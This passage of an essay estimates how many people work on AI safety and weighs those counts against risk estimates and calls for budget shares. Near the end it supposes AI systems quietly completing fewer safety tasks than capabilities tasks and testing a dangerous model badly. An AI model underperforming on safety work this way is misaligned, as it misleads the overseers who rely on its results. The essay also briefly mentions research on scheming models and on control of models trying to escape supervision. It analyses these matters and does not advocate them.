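The cuts have since reached national and international agencies. In 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced plans to cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000, including about 2,400 jobs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. WHO expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts by June 2026. Congress may also approve the cut in NIAID's trainees, which would leave fewer experienced researchers if another pandemic began in the 2030s.

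## AI safety: a fast-growing workforce and a disputed probability

While public-health agencies have been losing staff, AI safety has grown quickly from almost nothing. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a 2017 interview in which Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, said OpenAI's safety team was himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. By 2022 the whole field had about 400 full-time equivalents. By September 2025 it had about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

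### Who is in the count

The 2025 count lists 70 technical AI safety organisations and 45 others, found through web searches and an AI research tool. It estimates each organisation's FTEs from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts. The list had ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a member put its technical staff at about 18. It had 25 at a Cambridge institute, where a member thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 people and then with 40. A corrected list still came to about 1,100. The omissions are a larger problem, because the list leaves out academics who work on safety at ordinary universities, and many Chinese groups.

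The compiler fitted a curve to the technical organisations and found their staff had grown by 21% a year. That is probably too low, because he assumed every organisation had always been its present size. For example, he counted Google DeepMind as having 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. The rise from 300 technical FTEs in 2022 to 600 in 2025 implies growth of 26% a year, but that is probably too high, because the later search found organisations that the earlier one had missed.

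The staff of AI companies are especially hard to count:

| Employer | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Other FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office | not listed | 50 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | not listed | 10 |

This table lists 105 FTEs at the three companies. In March 2026 Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at the same three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Replacing the 105 with Olson's 373 would raise the field's total to about 1,370. Her method is not public, and "safety" can cover anything from researching deceptive AI to removing abusive posts, so the two counts may include different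 jobs.

Reorganisations make it even harder to follow a company's staff over time. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's statement that nearly half the OpenAI staff who had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, had left. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its six-person Mission Alignment group and moved the members into research and product teams, according to 苗 (2026), in the Chinese article *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*. After the head of its safety systems team left in July, the company put all safety staff under a vice-president for research and safety. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said this would involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models and releases.

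A count of safety-team members would drop by six with the end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, even if all six people went on doing the same work. They may have less freedom to object to a product once they work in the team that builds it. Several people who left OpenAI joined Anthropic's alignment team, which reduced OpenAI's safety staff but not the size of the field.

### Growth outside the dedicated organisations

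The number of papers is another measure of how much safety work researchers do. One group used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts, and found that 2,328 were about AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
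| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of AI safety papers roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, growing far faster than the staff of dedicated safety organisations. Most of the new papers came from outside these organisations. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked.

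If every paper took the same amount of work, and the 600 technical staff had produced those 150 papers, the 954 papers would represent about 3,800 people. On a logarithmic curve, a newcomer to a field of 3,800 adds about a sixth as much as a newcomer to a field of 600. The 3,800 figure is probably too high, because dedicated organisations publish much of their work as reports and blog posts, which the study didn't count, and the study missed some papers linked to those organisations. The boundary of the subject is also vague, since a paper on making image classifiers harder to fool may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

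The field is therefore less neglected than its headcount suggests, but some parts of it still have very few people. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Only 34 are about models that scheme or deceive, and nine are about control, or limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to escape supervision. Some of this work also appears outside conferences, but as in biosecurity, a newcomer should count only the people already doing the same task.

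Readers also compared the AI safety headcount with the 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in Britain in 2023. Many people in green jobs install or run equipment that already works, and each additional worker adds about as much as the one before. AI safety has few proven solutions to install, so we can't use the comparison to work out how many researchers the field needs.

### Estimates of the risk

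Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 they asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for one version of the question. This is much higher than that version's median of 5% because a minority thought the danger very large.

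Only 15% of those invited took part, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's organiser, notes in response that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median answer of 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

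Concern seems to have grown since. Alexander reports that in the 2024 round of the survey, over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance, and 72% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

Much lower figures come from the 2022 forecasting tournament that also produced estimates for pandemics. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists the median forecasts for AI:

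| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Individual estimates differed even more than the medians. Estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who put the chance at exactly zero.

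Superforecasters have a good record on political events, but not on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it less. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' tiny figures for 2030, since AI that arrives sooner can also do harm sooner. It is a weaker reason to distrust their figures for 2100, because someone can be wrong about when powerful AI will arrive but right that people will keep control of it.

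People in the field give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting on existential risk estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most people who attend such a meeting already think the risk is serious, as do most people who choose to attend a public event about it. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone spoke.

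Individual researchers disagree just as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his part in inventing deep learning, says he isn't worried. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers the debate that followed, in which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, though he thought the risk from current models was low.

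Some commentators suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products or to have their competitors regulated out of business. Alexander answers that academics with no stake in a company are just as worried, and that Amodei was already discussing the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. LeCun also runs an AI company, so not everyone with a financial interest in AI warns about the danger.

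Most of these probabilities are not low. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is almost 40 times the chance of a large asteroid impact within a century, as astronomers estimated it before they began their search. Hubinger's 10% is well above the roughly 3% at which spending became worthwhile in the corrected version of Jones's model. Both figures are high enough to take seriously without the reasoning of Pascal's mugging.

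### From the estimates to a number of researchers

The table uses the same assumptions as the biosecurity example. Each doubling of staff removes 1% of the risk, each researcher could otherwise prevent 40 deaths in a decade, and extinction would kill 8 billion people. Where an estimate covers more than a decade, the table spreads the risk evenly over that period.

| Source of the estimate | Risk per decade | Justified workforce |
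|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 1,400 |
| Tournament specialists, 3% by 2100 | 0.38% | 11,000 |
| AI researchers in 2023, 5% within a century | 0.5% | 14,000 |
| Meeting of February 2026, 25% by 2100 | 3.4% | 97,000 |
| Hubinger, over 10% within a decade | Over 10% | Over 290,000 |

If the field has about 1,370 people, it is almost exactly the right size on the superforecasters' estimate. It should be eight times larger on the specialists' estimate and more than 200 times larger on Hubinger's. The figure for how much risk each doubling of the workforce removes is invented, so the match with the superforecasters' estimate is a coincidence. If a doubling removed only 0.1% of the risk, the field should have 140 people on the superforecasters' estimate and 1,100 on the specialists'.

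The third and fourth rows also count disempowerment as if it killed everyone. Some people at the February meeting expected disempowerment to be much more likely than extinction, and one put extinction below 10%. With a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, the figure in the fourth row would fall to 39,000. The number of researchers to add for disempowerment without extinction depends on how bad it would be to live under the control of machines, which a survey of probabilities can't measure.

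The number of researchers also depends on the assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time. Two people who agree on the risk by 2100 can still disagree about how many researchers to hire this year if they expect the danger at different times. If a funder counted only the danger before 2030, the superforecasters' estimate would justify about four researchers and the specialists' about 720. That cutoff would be too strict, because work done now can also reduce later risks.

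The forum post that lists the tournament's forecasts also converts them into dollar values, using the superforecasters' figures, a value of $7 million per American life and a 3% discount rate. On this basis, removing 1% of the risk that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 would be worth about $300 million a year to the United States, enough for 600 researchers at $500,000 each. If every life in the world counted the same, it would be worth $7.7 billion a year, enough for about 15,500. These sums are the most it would be worth paying for such a reduction, and they don't show whether 600 or 15,500 researchers could achieve it.

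Someone who thinks the risk is high may also doubt that more researchers would help. At the February meeting, where the median estimate was 25%, people leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15% named technical research among the areas that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. However, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI. One critic noted that the question was ambiguous, since some people may have wanted every area to grow while others were dividing a fixed total. The answers still fit the stopping rule, under which the size of a risk matters only to the extent that another researcher can reduce it.

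### A third of the budget

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a target that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk.

If the four companies applied this share to their 11,000 staff, they would need about 3,700 people in safety, ten times as many as Olson found. The whole field would grow to about 4,700. On the assumptions in the last table, that is more than three times the number implied by the superforecasters' estimate and less than half the number implied by the specialists'. The target can only be right by luck, because the formula for the right number of researchers doesn't include the number of people who work on capabilities.

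A fixed ratio makes more sense for some kinds of safety work than for others. If testers have to examine every new model, a company that builds twice as many models needs twice as many testers. But a method for detecting deception, once found, may work on every model. The companies' growth also changes the ratio. According to Mentat, OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so while keeping the same number of safety staff, their share of the workforce would fall by almost half.

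The best argument for a common ratio is that it would ease the companies' prisoner's dilemma by placing a burden on all of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A ratio could remove part of that excuse. But it would need to define safety work strictly enough that companies couldn't meet it by renaming jobs.

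A share of the budget is different from a share of the staff, because AI companies spend so much on computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A third of that would pay for over 500,000 researcher-years at $500,000 each, far more than anyone could hire. Much of the computing, however, will serve customers rather than research. A company could meet a budget target by running more safety experiments without hiring anybody.

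OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling AI smarter than people and said the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, complained that resources had gone to products instead. Someone outside the company would need to check whether it met a target of a third.

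### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more useful. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements about which of two results was better, in order to teach it goals that are hard to write down. Companies later used the method to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for, and the revenue helped fund more powerful models.

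When a safety finding also speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI, the share of research time lost depends on how much time is left. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers will work for ten years before a dangerous system arrives, and one of their findings makes it arrive a month sooner. The field loses one month in 120, or about as much work as eight of the researchers would do in the decade. If only two years are left, it loses one month in 24, or about as much work as 42 researchers would do in those two years. The finding may still be worth having if it makes the system much safer.

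Companies have their own reasons to pay for alignment training, which makes a model follow instructions, so a charity that pays for more of it may add little. They gain less from evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and from control research, which limits what a model can do without supervision. Of the conference papers, 457 are on alignment training, 55 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and nine on control. A funder worried about speeding up AI would do better to start with the two smaller subjects.

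### Mentors, computing and time

The people at the February meeting broadly agreed that the field is short of talent, not money. Yet many of the fellowships that train beginners accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Fellowships for technical research expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count. One leading programme reports that 80% of its earlier graduates went on to work in AI safety. If the other programmes matched that rate, the field would gain at least 1,600 technical researchers in a year, whereas growth of 21% would add only about 130.

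Part of the gap may come from people who attend more than one fellowship or already have a job in the field, and short online programmes probably place fewer of their graduates. But hiring managers say they lack experienced researchers to supervise beginners, so they choose people who can work alone. If a quarter of the 600 technical staff can each supervise four newcomers, the field has 600 places for them. A charity that pays for another fellowship would then mainly increase competition for those places. It would achieve more by attracting experienced managers from other research fields, who needn't be outstanding researchers themselves.

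Computing power limits researchers who need to run experiments on large models, and it was the main subject of Leike's complaint. It matters much less to people who draft laws or study small models. Doubling the number of people who share a fixed supply of computing power halves each person's share, which is one way researchers can hinder one another.

Time may be the hardest limit. If the number of technical staff grew by 21% a year, the 600 in 2025 would become about 1,060 in 2028 and 2,760 in 2033, the year by which the median person at the February meeting gave AGI an even chance. At that rate, the whole field would take 12 years to grow from 1,100 people to the 11,000 that the specialists' estimate justifies. Todd's results suggest that forecasts of AI's arrival have tended to be too late, so there may be less time than this. That matters to anyone who would need five years of training,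 because the most important decisions may be made before they finish.

Shorter release cycles cause a similar problem within companies. Chen wrote that OpenAI now trains models much faster and releases them more often, and that coordinating safety work has become harder than ever. If a test takes six weeks and the company releases the model after four, more testers will help only if they can divide the work.

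### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do some of the work that a headcount is supposed to measure. The study of conference papers used a language model to read 55,794 titles and abstracts, which would take one person most of a working year at two minutes each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the report on the February meeting's survey. People checked every claim in it and found no errors.

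Sorting papers and summarising a survey are much easier than finding out how to make a powerful AI system safe, and it is often unclear what a good answer to that problem would look like. People at the February meeting disagreed about whether to rely on AI for that research. Some thought this could work, while others doubted that it was much different from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. AI can also speed up work on capabilities. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the core of the company's business plan is building AI that improves AI. If AI speeds up both kinds of work equally, safety researchers get more done each month but have fewer months to work.

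How much another researcher adds depends on how much the AI systems still need people. Suppose that 1,000 researchers use AI systems that do as much work as another 9,000. If the systems need no supervision, a new researcher adds one unit of work to 10,000. If every nine units of AI work need one person to check them, a new researcher allows nine more units of AI work and so adds ten units in total, the same 0.1% increase as one more researcher would have added before AI.

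A company that checks its AI systems too little could also misjudge how much safety research it is getting. Suppose it assigns equal numbers of AI systems to safety and capabilities, and they complete 80% of their capabilities tasks but only 60% of equally hard safety tasks, because mistakes in safety work are harder to spot. Systems that should do the work of 1,000 safety researchers would then do the work of 750. One person who found and fixed the fault would add as much research as 250 new researchers would. Unreliable results can also cause harm beyond the lost output, because a team may release a dangerous model after an AI system tests it badly.

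A team of 20 with a lot of computing power may now do more research than 200 people without it, although 20 people may be too few to notice what their AI systems have left undone. A funder who wants to know how much safety work is going on in 2026 should therefore ask how much computing power that work gets, how much of the work AI systems do, and how many people check the results.
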